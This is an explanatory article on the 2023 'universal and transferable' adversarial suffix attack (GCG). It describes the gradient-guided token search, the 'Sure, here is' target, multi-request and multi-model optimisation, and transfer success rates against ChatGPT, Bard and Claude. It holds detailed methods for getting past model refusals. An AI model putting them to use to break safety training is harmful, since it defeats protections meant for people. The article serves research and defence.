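# Adversarial suffixes found on open models that broke ChatGPT, Bard and Claude in 2023

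## Chatbots, refusals and adversarial examples before July 2023

An adversarial suffix is text, often gibberish to a human reader, that an attacker adds to the end of a request so that a chatbot answers what it would normally refuse. A search program composes the suffix. In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues reported in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that they had found such suffixes using small language models that anyone can download. The same suffixes also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, whose internals the researchers could not see, though success rates varied widely.

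The result combined two fields that had developed mostly separately. Chatbot companies had been working out how to train models to decline harmful requests, while image recognition researchers had spent a decade studying tiny changes to pictures that make a classifier fail.

### Tokens, templates and refusals

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. Given the tokens $x_1$ to $x_n$, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one, written $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$. The software around the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply of $H$ tokens is therefore a product:

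$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

Each token of the reply becomes part of the input for all later tokens, so the first few words strongly influence the rest.

The chat program builds this input by wrapping the user's message in a template that the user does not see. The template usually begins with a system prompt, which might tell the model to be helpful and harmless. A marker then opens the user's turn, the message follows, and another marker opens the assistant's turn, from which the model continues. An outsider controls only the message, but a suffix at the end of it sits almost directly before the start of the reply.

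Next-token prediction does not by itself teach a model to refuse requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. To address this, they trained OpenAI's GPT-3 in three steps with the help of 40 contractors. First, the contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. Next, the contractors ranked several outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which output people would prefer. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts to adjust the language model towards outputs that the reward model scored highly.

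The contractors preferred the tuned model's outputs to the original GPT-3's about 85% of the time. The gain in safety was more modest, with about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respectful language.

Refusal training uses the same method, with harmful requests among the prompts and refusals as the preferred answers. For GPT-4, OpenAI collected rankings from labelers who deliberately tried to get around the intended behaviour. It also rewrote forbidden requests into near-identical harmless ones, so that it could train the model not to refuse those too. According to OpenAI's own measurement, GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which gives this figure, also reports that training against circumvention had not fully solved jailbreaks. This training makes some replies less likely after prompts like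 those in the training data, but the model can still produce them, which is why Zou and colleagues describe it as after-the-fact "repair" of models already capable of harmful output.

A jailbreak is any input that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. The term comes from bypassing restrictions on devices such as iPhones. In early 2023 people wrote jailbreaks by hand and swapped them online. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) described a website where Alex Albert, a computer science student, collected them and visitors voted on how well they worked. One common kind relied on role-play. ChatGPT would refuse to explain how to pick a lock, but it might give step-by-step instructions if the user first asked it to play a villainous accomplice. The same prompt worked only occasionally on GPT-4, which was then new. These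 jailbreaks were readable and took ingenuity to write, and a company that had seen one could train its model against it.

### Gradients and adversarial images

Researchers instead computed the 2023 suffixes using a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone can download and inspect the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model runs on its owner's computers, and outsiders can only send it queries through a website or a programming interface.

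An attacker who has a model's weights can efficiently compute the gradient of its loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from a desired output. The gradient with respect to the input lists how fast the loss changes when each number in the input changes slightly. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one pass from the output back to the input, multiplying by each layer's weights along the way. Developers use the same procedure in training to adjust the weights while the data stays fixed, whereas an attacker uses it to adjust the data and leaves the weights fixed. Without the weights, an attacker can still estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and observing the results, but this takes hundreds of queries per gradient even for a small picture of 784 pixels, and many services return only a final answer, without the loss.

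Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used this kind of computation on image classifiers. For a picture $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ with which the classifier $f$ gives that label:

$$\text{minimize } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to } f(x+r) = l$$

with the altered pixels still inside the permitted range. They called the results adversarial examples. In their best-known figure a school of unrelated pictures, which the network AlexNet had classified correctly, all come out as "ostrich" after changes that a viewer can hardly detect. These changes are nothing like ordinary noise. Random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits barely readable still left one classifier right about half the time, while computed changes roughly a sixteenth of that size brought a classifier's accuracy down to zero.

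Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple account of how so little can do so much. Take a linear model, which multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and allow each input to change by at most $\epsilon$. If every input moves in the direction of the sign of its weight, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. No single pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$, but the total grows with the number of pixels, and pictures have a great many. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, and proposed the change

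$$\eta = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

where $J$ is the loss, $y$ the correct label and $\theta$ the weights. The weights appear in the formula, so the attacker must have them. One gradient computation was enough to change how GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, labelled a picture, with an $\epsilon$ about as small as the finest step that an ordinary image file records. The problem has not gone away for images: *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is still concerned with it.

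### Transfer between classifiers

Szegedy and colleagues already had evidence that keeping a model's weights secret would not be enough to protect it, because adversarial examples made for one network could also fool another. They split a set of 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each, so networks from different halves shared no training images. Adversarial digits made for a network from the first half fooled an identically built network from the second half 5.9% of the time, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. The effect was weak, perhaps unsurprisingly, since the smallest possible change takes an image only just over the first network's decision boundary. When they enlarged the changes by about half, the rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise of the new size.

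This is transfer: an attack computed on a source model succeeds on a target model that played no part in the computation. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, defined it as a count. If $\delta_x$ is the change that fools a source model $f$ on input $x$, then transfer to a target $f'$ is the number of inputs in a test set $X$ on which the target's answer changes too:

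$$\Omega_X(f, f') = \left|\{\, f'(x) \neq f'(x+\delta_x) : x \in X \,\}\right|$$

They measured transfer between several types of digit classifier, and even in these early tests the rate depended heavily on the pair of models. More than 94% of the adversarial digits transferred between logistic regression models, a simple linear type, trained on separate sets of 10,000 digits. Between deep neural networks, at least 49% did. A decision tree, which classifies by a chain of yes-or-no tests, misclassified up to 89% of the digits made for other types of model, whereas a deep network misclassified between 0.8% and 38%.

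Papernot and colleagues also turned it into an attack on closed systems. They uploaded a standard set of digits to Amazon's and Google's machine-learning services, let each service train a classifier, and then acted as if they knew nothing about either one. They sent 800 queries, recorded only the labels returned, and trained their own model to imitate the classifiers. Because they had this substitute's weights, they could use it to compute adversarial digits. Amazon's classifier got 96.19% of them wrong and Google's 88.94%.

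The figures need careful reading because recognising digits is an easy task and the attack could visibly alter the images, shifting each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from black at 0 to white at 1. Amazon's service also turned out to use logistic regression, the same type of model as the substitute, and attacks transferred best between models of this type. The Google result is more informative because Google had never disclosed its method. Even so, the technique was public by 2016. An attacker could train or find an open stand-in for the closed model, attack the stand-in, and send the result to the target.

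### Why text is harder

The recipe is harder to apply to language models because tokens are discrete. A pixel can be made slightly darker, but a token can only be replaced with another entry in the vocabulary. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, so estimates based on it may be badly wrong when a whole token is swapped. Trying every combination is infeasible because each added position multiplies the number of possible strings by the size of the vocabulary, which is in the tens of thousands.

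A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers that can vary continuously. Zou and colleagues found it relatively trivial to attack a model by adjusting these numbers directly. But the adjusted numbers usually don't match any real token, so they usually can't be entered into the public chatbots, which accept only text.

The other difficulty is that readers can see any change to a text, and the change may alter its meaning. If an attacker changes "good" to "bad" in a film review and the classifier changes its label, the classifier has made no mistake. Researchers who attacked text classifiers therefore restricted their changes, for example by only swapping in synonyms. This is mostly not a problem when attacking a chatbot trained to refuse, because no addition to a forbidden request should make it comply. If it complies after an attacker adds a suffix of plain junk, that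 is a real failure.

Some attacks on text had already transferred from one language model to another. Zou and colleagues recount that Wallace and colleagues (2019) transferred examples from a small version of GPT-2 to a larger one, and that Jones and colleagues (2023) found that about half of a set of three-token prompts that drew toxic text from GPT-2 did the same with OpenAI's davinci-002. Automatic searches for adversarial prompts had done poorly against chatbots trained to refuse.

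### The models

The models in the 2023 experiments differ in how much outsiders know about them and in how closely they are related.

| Model | Maker | Access | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Team from several universities | Open weights | LLaMA, fine-tuned on shared ChatGPT conversations |
| Guanaco | Dettmers and colleagues | Open weights | LLaMA, fine-tuned on crowd-sourced dialogues |
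| Llama 2-Chat | Meta | Open weights | Llama 2, with human feedback and safety training |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | OpenAI | Closed | OpenAI's own models, behind ChatGPT |
| PaLM 2 | Google | Closed | Google's own model, behind Bard |
| Claude 1 and Claude 2 | Anthropic | Closed | Anthropic's own models |

Meta released LLaMA, a family of models, to researchers in February 2023. According to *LLaMA* (2023), Meta trained the models only on publicly available data. They were base models, which continue text and have no specific training as chatbots. Other groups quickly built chatbots on them.

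The Vicuna Team (2023) trained Vicuna on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a sharing site. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost around $300. The team warned that it had not sufficiently optimised Vicuna for safety, and it described no separate training stage for refusals. Vicuna presumably learned to refuse from ChatGPT's refusals in the training data. Vicuna partly imitates ChatGPT, much as the substitute models of 2016 imitated their targets. This similarity to ChatGPT matters for interpreting the later results.

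Guanaco is built on the same base model but was not trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Tim Dettmers and colleagues made it to demonstrate a low-memory method of fine-tuning, which they describe in *QLoRA* (2023). They trained it without reinforcement learning, on dialogues from a crowd-sourcing project that barred contributors from using GPT models. They also call Vicuna a distillation of OpenAI's GPT models, meaning that it was trained on those models' outputs.

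Llama 2-Chat was one of the harder open models to attack. Meta released it in July 2023 in sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. *Llama 2* (2023) describes its training with reinforcement learning from human feedback and a separate stage of fine-tuning for safety.

Much less is on record about the closed models. The Vicuna Team complained in March 2023 that ChatGPT's training and architecture remained unclear, and outsiders knew little more about Bard or Claude. Zou and colleagues attacked fixed March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the model they list as Claude 1 was Anthropic's claude-instant-1.

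## How the search for a suffix works

A program that searches for suffixes needs a score to compare them. Zou and colleagues used the probability that the model begins its reply by agreeing to the request. If a user asks for a tutorial on a forbidden subject, for example, the program looks for the suffix most likely to make the model begin with "Sure, here is a tutorial on" that subject. Their search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), combines parts of other researchers' published methods, with one seemingly minor change.

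### The target

Write $x_{1:n}$ for the whole input, with the template and the suffix included, and $x^\star_{n+1:n+H}$ for the $H$ tokens of the target opening. The loss is the negative logarithm of the target's probability:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

The probability of the opening is a product of token probabilities, so the logarithm turns it into a sum with one term per token, and the minus sign makes lower values better. If a model gave each of four target tokens a probability of one half, the whole target would have a probability of 1/16 and a loss of about 2.8. At a loss of zero the model would be certain to produce the target. The attacker may change only the suffix $s$. If it has $\ell$ tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of $V$, and $\mathcal{L}(s)$ is the loss with the rest of the input held fixed, the program is looking for

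$$s^{*} = \arg\min_{s \,\in\, \{1,\dots,V\}^{\ell}} \mathcal{L}(s)$$

Zou and colleagues decided against targeting a complete forbidden answer because a request usually has many acceptable answers, and the model may be unlikely to produce the one the attacker wrote down. A full answer also fits only one request, and they wanted a suffix that would work with many.

A short, fixed target also requires less computation, because the program can feed in the request and the target together and get the probabilities of all the target tokens from a single pass through the model. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, considered a more direct objective, which would score the model's actual reply for toxicity. The program would then have to generate the reply token by token and run backpropagation through every step.

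A short opening is enough to steer the rest of the reply. Carlini and colleagues found that a model which begins its reply with harmful text will continue in the same way without further help from the attacker. Zou and colleagues found the same with an agreeable opening, and describe this as switching the model into a kind of "mode". The term describes the model's behaviour, and they had not measured anything inside the model.

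Zou and colleagues made the target repeat the request, instead of using only the word "Sure", so that a suffix that changes the subject would score badly. In earlier attacks that used images as input, targeting only the first token had often been enough. With text, however, a suffix that amounts to "never mind, tell me a joke" would make "Sure" very likely. The model would then tell a joke, and the search would have reached a low loss with a useless suffix.

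Users had already tried a manual version of this idea by asking the chatbot to start its answer with "Sure". According to Zou and colleagues, this worked only marginally, and slightly better refusal training could often stop it. The search has the same goal but does not depend on the model obeying an instruction. It keeps changing the suffix until that opening becomes probable, whatever the suffix looks like.

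### One step of the search

A model normally converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, by looking it up in a table. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026), which adapts GCG to find texts that strongly activate chosen features inside a model, explains that a multiplication gives the same result. Token $a$ is represented as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in place $a$ and a 0 in each of the other $V-1$ places. Multiplying this vector by the matrix whose rows are the embeddings gives row $a$. Unlike the lookup, this multiplication provides a usable gradient for discrete tokens.

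Backpropagation can therefore continue past the embedding to the one-hot vector itself. For each position in the suffix it gives $V$ numbers, one for every token in the vocabulary. Let $w_a$ and $w_b$ be the embeddings of the current token $a$ and a possible replacement $b$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. The estimated effect of the swap is

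$$\mathcal{L}(b) - \mathcal{L}(a) \approx (w_b - w_a) \cdot g$$

The term $w_a \cdot g$ is the same for all replacements at a position, so the program only needs to find the tokens with the most negative $w_b \cdot g$. One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give these estimates for every token at every position.

A single step of GCG then runs like this:

1. The program computes the gradient for the current suffix.
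2. At each position, it shortlists the $k$ tokens with the most negative values.
3. It makes $B$ copies of the suffix and changes one token in each copy, picking a position at random and then a token at random from the shortlist for that position.
4. It runs the model on every copy and computes the exact loss.
5. The copy with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix.

The method is called "greedy" because it always takes the best available swap without planning ahead, and "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time. The starting text is arbitrary, and the paper's illustration uses a row of exclamation marks. In the published pseudocode, step 5 compares the copies only with one another, not with the suffix they came from. If none is an improvement, the best copy still replaces the old suffix and the loss goes up for a while.

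A toy example with invented numbers shows why the fourth step is necessary. Suppose a user asks a small model for a fact about otters, and the target is "Sure, here is a fact about otters". The suffix is one token, currently "table", and the loss is 3.0, which corresponds to a probability of about 5%. Four tokens could replace it.

| Replacement | Estimated change in loss | Estimated loss | Exact loss |
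|---|---|---|---|
| maple | −1.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| please | −0.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| seven | −0.7 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| cup | +0.4 | 3.4 | 2.2 |

Choosing "maple" would make the suffix worse, with an exact loss of 3.4, even though the gradient estimate ranks it best by a wide margin. With a shortlist of three, GCG discards "cup" without testing it, although "cup" would have lowered the loss. It then runs the model on the other three words and keeps "please", which lowers the loss to 1.9 and raises the probability of the target to about 15%. If the random draw had included only "maple" and "seven", GCG would have chosen "seven" and might have found "please" in a later step. In either case, it computes a new gradient before the next swap because the old one applied to the previous suffix.

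The estimate goes wrong because it extends the slope at the current token in a straight line to another token. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a paper that uses similar searches to find tokens that models handle badly, points out that such an approximation is most accurate close to its starting point, and a replacement token can lie far away. *Faster-GCG* (2024) measured how far off the estimates are in practice. Every ten steps, it compared the gradient's ranking of the candidates with their ranking by exact loss, using 640 samples in all, and calculated a coefficient of agreement that would be 1 for identical rankings. The coefficient was 0.044, or almost no agreement. A correction that takes the distance between tokens into account raised it to 0.285.

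These figures are surprisingly poor for a gradient-based method. But a shortlist of a few hundred tokens can be useful even if its order is wrong, as long as it contains some swaps that lower the loss, because the exact evaluations will find them. Much of GCG is therefore trial and error, and the gradient only narrows down which swaps to try.

### The size of the search

In the main experiments the suffix had 20 tokens, the shortlist 256 tokens per position, and each step tried 512 swaps. The program ran for 500 steps. The models built on LLaMA have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the number of possible suffixes is

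$$32{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{90}$$

At each step the shortlists hold $20 \times 256 = 5{,}120$ candidate swaps, of which the program tests at most a tenth. Over a whole run it evaluates $512 \times 500 = 256{,}000$ strings, a tiny share of the possible suffixes. The search still sometimes succeeds, which suggests that successful suffixes are not extremely rare, or at least that a path of single swaps often leads to one.

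A simpler program could skip the gradient and test every possible swap at every step, but that would take about 640,000 evaluations per step, 1,250 times as many as GCG uses. Zou and colleagues found that exhaustive greedy searches of this kind typically perform well but need too much computation in most settings. The gradient saves computation, even if it ranks tokens badly.

GCG is slow compared with attacks on image classifiers. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, put it at 513,000 model evaluations spread over two models, which fits 256,000 trials and 500 gradient computations on each. An attack on an image classifier may need only one to five gradient computations. They conclude that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in computer vision. The attacker does this computation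 before the attack, though, and once a suffix exists, anyone can paste it after a request.

### One suffix for many requests

A search like the one above produces a suffix for one request on one model. To get a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues ran it on 25 harmful requests at once. Each request $x^{(j)}$ has its own target opening and so its own loss $\mathcal{L}_j$, but all of them share the suffix $p$, and the program minimises the sum

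$$\sum_{j=1}^{m_c} \mathcal{L}_j\!\left(x^{(j)} \,\|\, p\right)$$

where $\|$ stands for joining two pieces of text and $m_c$ is the number of requests in play so far. The program adds up the gradients of these requests to make the shortlists, and adds up their exact losses to choose the winning swap. Before adding the gradients it clips each one to unit length. Otherwise a request with an unusually steep loss could determine the shortlist on its own.

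The count $m_c$ starts at one. The program optimises the suffix for the first request alone until it succeeds, then adds the second request and optimises it for both, and so on up to 25. Zou and colleagues got better results this way than by optimising for all the requests from the start. They do not explain why, but presumably a suffix that already works on ten requests is a much better starting point for the eleventh than an arbitrary string.

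The search can use several models in the same way, adding their losses to the sum. The models need the same tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, because the program can add two gradients only if each position stands for the same token in both. Vicuna and Guanaco meet this condition because both descend from LLaMA. Gradients for embeddings would be harder to add, since each model has its own embeddings. The condition applies only during the search, because the finished suffix is ordinary text that a chatbot with a different tokenizer can process.

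Zou and colleagues prepared three suffixes to test on other companies' chatbots, using the same 25 requests for each. Two came from runs on the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, with different random seeds. The third came from a run that also included two sizes of Guanaco. Making a suffix universal multiplies the computation, because the program has to try each swap on every model and every request added so far. With 25 requests and two models, one step can take up to 25,600 evaluations and a run of 500 steps up to 12.8 million, though the actual number is lower because the program adds most requests late in the run.

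### Earlier algorithms

The one-hot gradient goes back to *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which attacked classifiers that read text letter by letter. In one example, the classifier labeled a news item about the mood in Soweto on its hundredth birthday "World" with 57% confidence. Changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P changed the label to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. HotFlip picks the swap with the best estimate without testing the alternatives, so it needs only one forward and one backward pass per swap. When one swap is not enough, it follows several promising sequences of swaps in parallel. With ten sequences and up to a tenth of the letters changed, it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the news items.

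*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) added the exact check. Its program takes one position in the prompt, shortlists tokens for it by gradient, runs the model on each of them and keeps the best. The researchers wanted to find out what a language model had learned in training, not to make it misbehave, so they searched for words that would get it to do a task such as judging whether a film review is favourable. With the resulting prompt, the model RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, against 85.2% with a prompt the researchers had written by hand. The program had added the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after the review. This was evidence that a search could find a string that looks like nonsense but steers a language model better than a sensible sentence does.

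GCG differs from AutoPrompt in one way, which Zou and colleagues call a "seemingly minor change". AutoPrompt first chooses a position and then compares tokens only for that position, while GCG compares token swaps at all positions and keeps the one with the lowest exact loss. If the position AutoPrompt chooses already holds a good token, it may gain little in that step, but GCG can change a token elsewhere.

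Two other algorithms avoid direct swaps and work with continuous quantities for as long as possible. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEZ, which adjusts a list of freely varying vectors, one per token. At each step, PEZ finds the real tokens whose embeddings are nearest to these vectors, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the free vectors. A small update to a real token's embedding would be lost when the program rounded it back to the nearest token, but the free vectors accumulate small updates until the nearest token changes. Wen and colleagues used PEZ mainly to find short prompts for image generators. Given a picture of a campfire under the Milky Way, it found an eight-token prompt that included "campfire" and "milkyway" and led the generator to make similar pictures.

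GBDA, short for Gradient-based Distributional Attack, searches for a probability distribution over strings. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, gave every token in the vocabulary an adjustable probability at every position. The model receives a blend of embeddings, weighted by randomly perturbed versions of these probabilities. Because the blend varies smoothly, ordinary gradient descent can adjust the probabilities. At the end, the program draws actual strings from the distribution and tests them until one works. GBDA did very well against classifiers. In one test on a GPT-2 model that classified Yelp reviews, it cut accuracy from 97.8% to 2.9%.

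About a month before the GCG paper, Carlini and colleagues tested GBDA and ARCA on the chatbot Vicuna, where both did much worse than on the original GPT-2. Jones and colleagues had used ARCA for the earlier transfer from GPT-2 to davinci-002. ARCA is related to AutoPrompt but also averages gradients taken at several possible swaps. Each method had to make the model produce one to three particular toxic tokens by adding up to 30 tokens of adversarial text after the user's question. ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2 and 8% of the time on Vicuna, and GBDA succeeded 16% and 1% of the time.

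### Results on the open models

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, PEZ and GBDA on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, using AdvBench, a benchmark they wrote for the purpose. Its first part contains 500 harmful strings, 16 tokens long on average, and an attack succeeds only if the model outputs the exact string. The second part contains 500 harmful requests, and an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply. Deciding this sometimes took human judgement.

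The table gives attack success rates in per cent. For the exact strings and the individual requests, the program ran a separate search for each of 100 cases. The last two columns show the results for a single suffix, tested on the 25 requests used in the search and then on 100 others.

| Model | Method | Exact strings | Individual requests | One suffix, 25 requests from the search | One suffix, 100 unseen requests |
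|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Vicuna-7B | PEZ | 0 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | PEZ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57 | 56 | 88 | 84 |

(For GCG on exact strings from Llama 2, the paper's text gives 55% in one place and 57% in another.)

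Switching from AutoPrompt to GCG made almost no difference on Vicuna. Both methods succeeded on 98% of unseen requests. AutoPrompt, published in 2020 for harmless purposes, was therefore enough to break the refusals of a popular 2023 chatbot once Zou and colleagues added the target response and the multi-request procedure. Vicuna was perhaps easy to break, given its makers' own warning about safety.

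The change made a large difference on harder tasks. On Llama 2, which Meta had trained specifically for safety, the success rate on unseen requests rose from 35% to 84%. For exact strings, it rose from 25% to 88% on Vicuna and from 3% to 57% on Llama 2. The results for exact strings are stronger evidence because they come from 100 separate searches per method and model. Each figure for unseen requests comes from one suffix from one run, and luck can affect a run. Cardoso and colleagues, using GCG for a different purpose, found that searches from different starting points ended with drastically different losses.

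Zou and colleagues gave GCG and AutoPrompt the same nominal number of trials per step, 512, but the comparison may not isolate the benefit of choosing among positions. With a shortlist of 256 tokens, a single position offers at most 256 different swaps, so on the stated settings at least half of AutoPrompt's trials would have been repeats. GCG had 5,120 different swaps to draw from. Some of its advantage may therefore come from testing more distinct strings. This makes no practical difference to an attacker, but it could help explain why the change worked, which Zou and colleagues do not investigate.

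PEZ and GBDA did so badly that differences in settings probably do not explain it, but their comparison with GCG was uneven. Zou and colleagues ran 16 sequences in parallel for each of them and took the best, which required 8,000 gradient computations over 500 steps, while GCG used 256,000 evaluations. They also left ARCA out of the comparison, although it was the stronger of the two attacks tested by Carlini and colleagues, and suggested that a version of it that considers all positions might beat GCG.

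In the table, GCG found a working suffix for only 56% of individual requests on Llama 2, yet one universal suffix worked on 84% of requests that were not used to find it. This is odd, because a suffix tailored to one request should do at least as well as a general one. Summing over many requests may smooth out some of the noise in the gradients, and the universal search also used far more computation. Many of the 44 requests on which the individual search failed probably did have a working suffix that it missed. Carlini and colleagues had already argued, about older attacks, that a failed search is weak evidence that a model is safe, because the search may have missed a working attack.

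Jain and colleagues later ran GCG, optimising suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B together. The suffixes succeeded 79% of the time on Vicuna and 96% on Guanaco.

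## What happened when the suffixes were tried on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zou and colleagues were discussing their successful attack on Meta's open chatbot when one of them, Zifan Wang, decided to try it on ChatGPT. To their surprise, it worked. Matt Fredrikson, also on the team, concluded that people can attack a closed model with a trillion parameters by studying smaller ones that are free to download.

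In 2016, Papernot and colleagues had to train their own substitute model before they could attack Amazon's and Google's classifiers. By 2023, other people had published suitable substitutes online, so searching for a suffix required no queries to the target.

### The test

The researchers joined the three suffixes from their searches on Vicuna and Guanaco end to end to make a fourth, about 60 tokens long. They then tried the suffixes on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and PaLM 2, with 388 harmful requests that they had not used in the search.

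The requests came from AdvBench, and a language model wrote most of them. Zou and colleagues wrote 50 by hand, then repeatedly showed five examples to an uncensored variant of Vicuna and asked it for ten more. The requests cover subjects such as hacking, identity theft and incitement to violence. Requests made this way probably resemble one another and the 25 used in the search, so the test shows that a suffix works on new but similar requests. Requests collected from many different people would have been a harder test.

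As in the tests on open models, a reasonable attempt at the task counted as a success, whether or not the answer was correct. A success rate of 80% therefore means that the model attempted 80% of the requests. It does not measure how many of the replies would have been useful to a criminal.

The researchers set the temperature to zero for the OpenAI and Anthropic models. At this setting a model always picks the most probable next token, so the same input should always give the same reply. They kept PaLM 2 on its default settings, where it picks tokens partly at random, because they had found that this made harmful replies more likely. They checked eight PaLM 2 replies to each input and counted a success if any of them complied.

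For comparison, the researchers also sent the requests without a computed suffix, both alone and with an added instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's", a trick users had already been trying by hand.

### Success rates on the closed models

The table gives attack success rates in per cent over the 388 requests.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
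| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request and "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Suffix from Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three joined into one | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Ensemble (any of the four works) | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The suffix found using Vicuna and Guanaco is the plainest evidence of transfer, because the same string, from a single search, was tried on all five models. It worked on 184 of the 388 requests with GPT-3.5, 146 with Claude 1, 140 with PaLM 2, 113 with GPT-4 and 7 with Claude 2. The search used none of these five models, although Vicuna's training on ChatGPT conversations may have helped the suffix work on GPT-3.5.

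The baselines matter most for GPT-4, which complied with 31 of the plain requests, while GPT-3.5 complied with 7. This is odd because OpenAI had measured GPT-4 as much stricter than GPT-3.5. But OpenAI used different requests and its own standard of judgement, and GPT-4 may have answered some of the milder requests. An estimate of what a suffix adds on GPT-4 should start from the 8% of plain requests that worked, or from 13% if the attacker would have thought to ask the model to begin its answer with "Sure" anyway. Neither baseline ever worked on the Claude models or PaLM 2.

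The table has no row for suffixes of 20 random tokens, which would have been the equivalent of the random noise that Szegedy and colleagues used as a control. Random text would have to be remarkably effective to explain 146 successes against none on Claude 1, so the missing control doesn't undermine the main result, but it does make the very small numbers for Claude 2 harder to interpret.

Adding Guanaco to the search seems to have raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, while the rate on GPT-4 fell from 34.5% to 29.1%. But the researchers ran only three searches, two without Guanaco and one with it, and searches with different random choices can produce very different results. The third suffix may have worked on Claude 1 because of Guanaco or by chance, and more searches of each kind would have shown which.

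Joining the suffixes into one string helped on GPT-3.5 but hardly anywhere else. Zou and colleagues report that GPT-4 more often failed to understand the longer input and asked for clarification, which counts as a failed attack even though the model didn't refuse. The attack's success rate on PaLM 2 fell by more than half. On Claude 1, the joined string did about as well as the Vicuna and Guanaco suffix it contained, and the researchers suspect that the two Vicuna suffixes added little.

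The researchers also tried the short suffixes on open models that had not been used to find them, including Falcon, MPT, ChatGLM and Llama 2-Chat. The attack succeeded close to 100% of the time on several of these models, but much less often on ChatGLM. The near-perfect result on another model, Pythia, is uninformative because instructing it to start with "Sure, here's" worked equally well.

### What the ensemble figures mean

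Most people who quoted the study quoted the ensemble row, which allows an attacker up to four attempts per request. This is a fair measure of what a persistent attacker can do, since someone who gets a refusal can easily paste in the next string. It is a poor guide to what happens when someone copies one string from a website and tries it once. The rows for single suffixes are closer to that case.

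How much the extra attempts help depends on whether the suffixes work on different requests. If three suffixes succeed at rates $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, and success with one has no bearing on success with another, the share of requests that fall to at least one is

$$1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3)$$

For GPT-4, the rates of 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2% give

$$1 - 0.655 \times 0.709 \times 0.758 \approx 0.65$$

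The observed figure was 46.9%. The same calculation for the other models, using the three suffix rows of the table, comes out as follows.

| Model | Expected if the suffixes worked independently (%) | Observed ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 93 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 63 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 3 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 63 | 66.0 |

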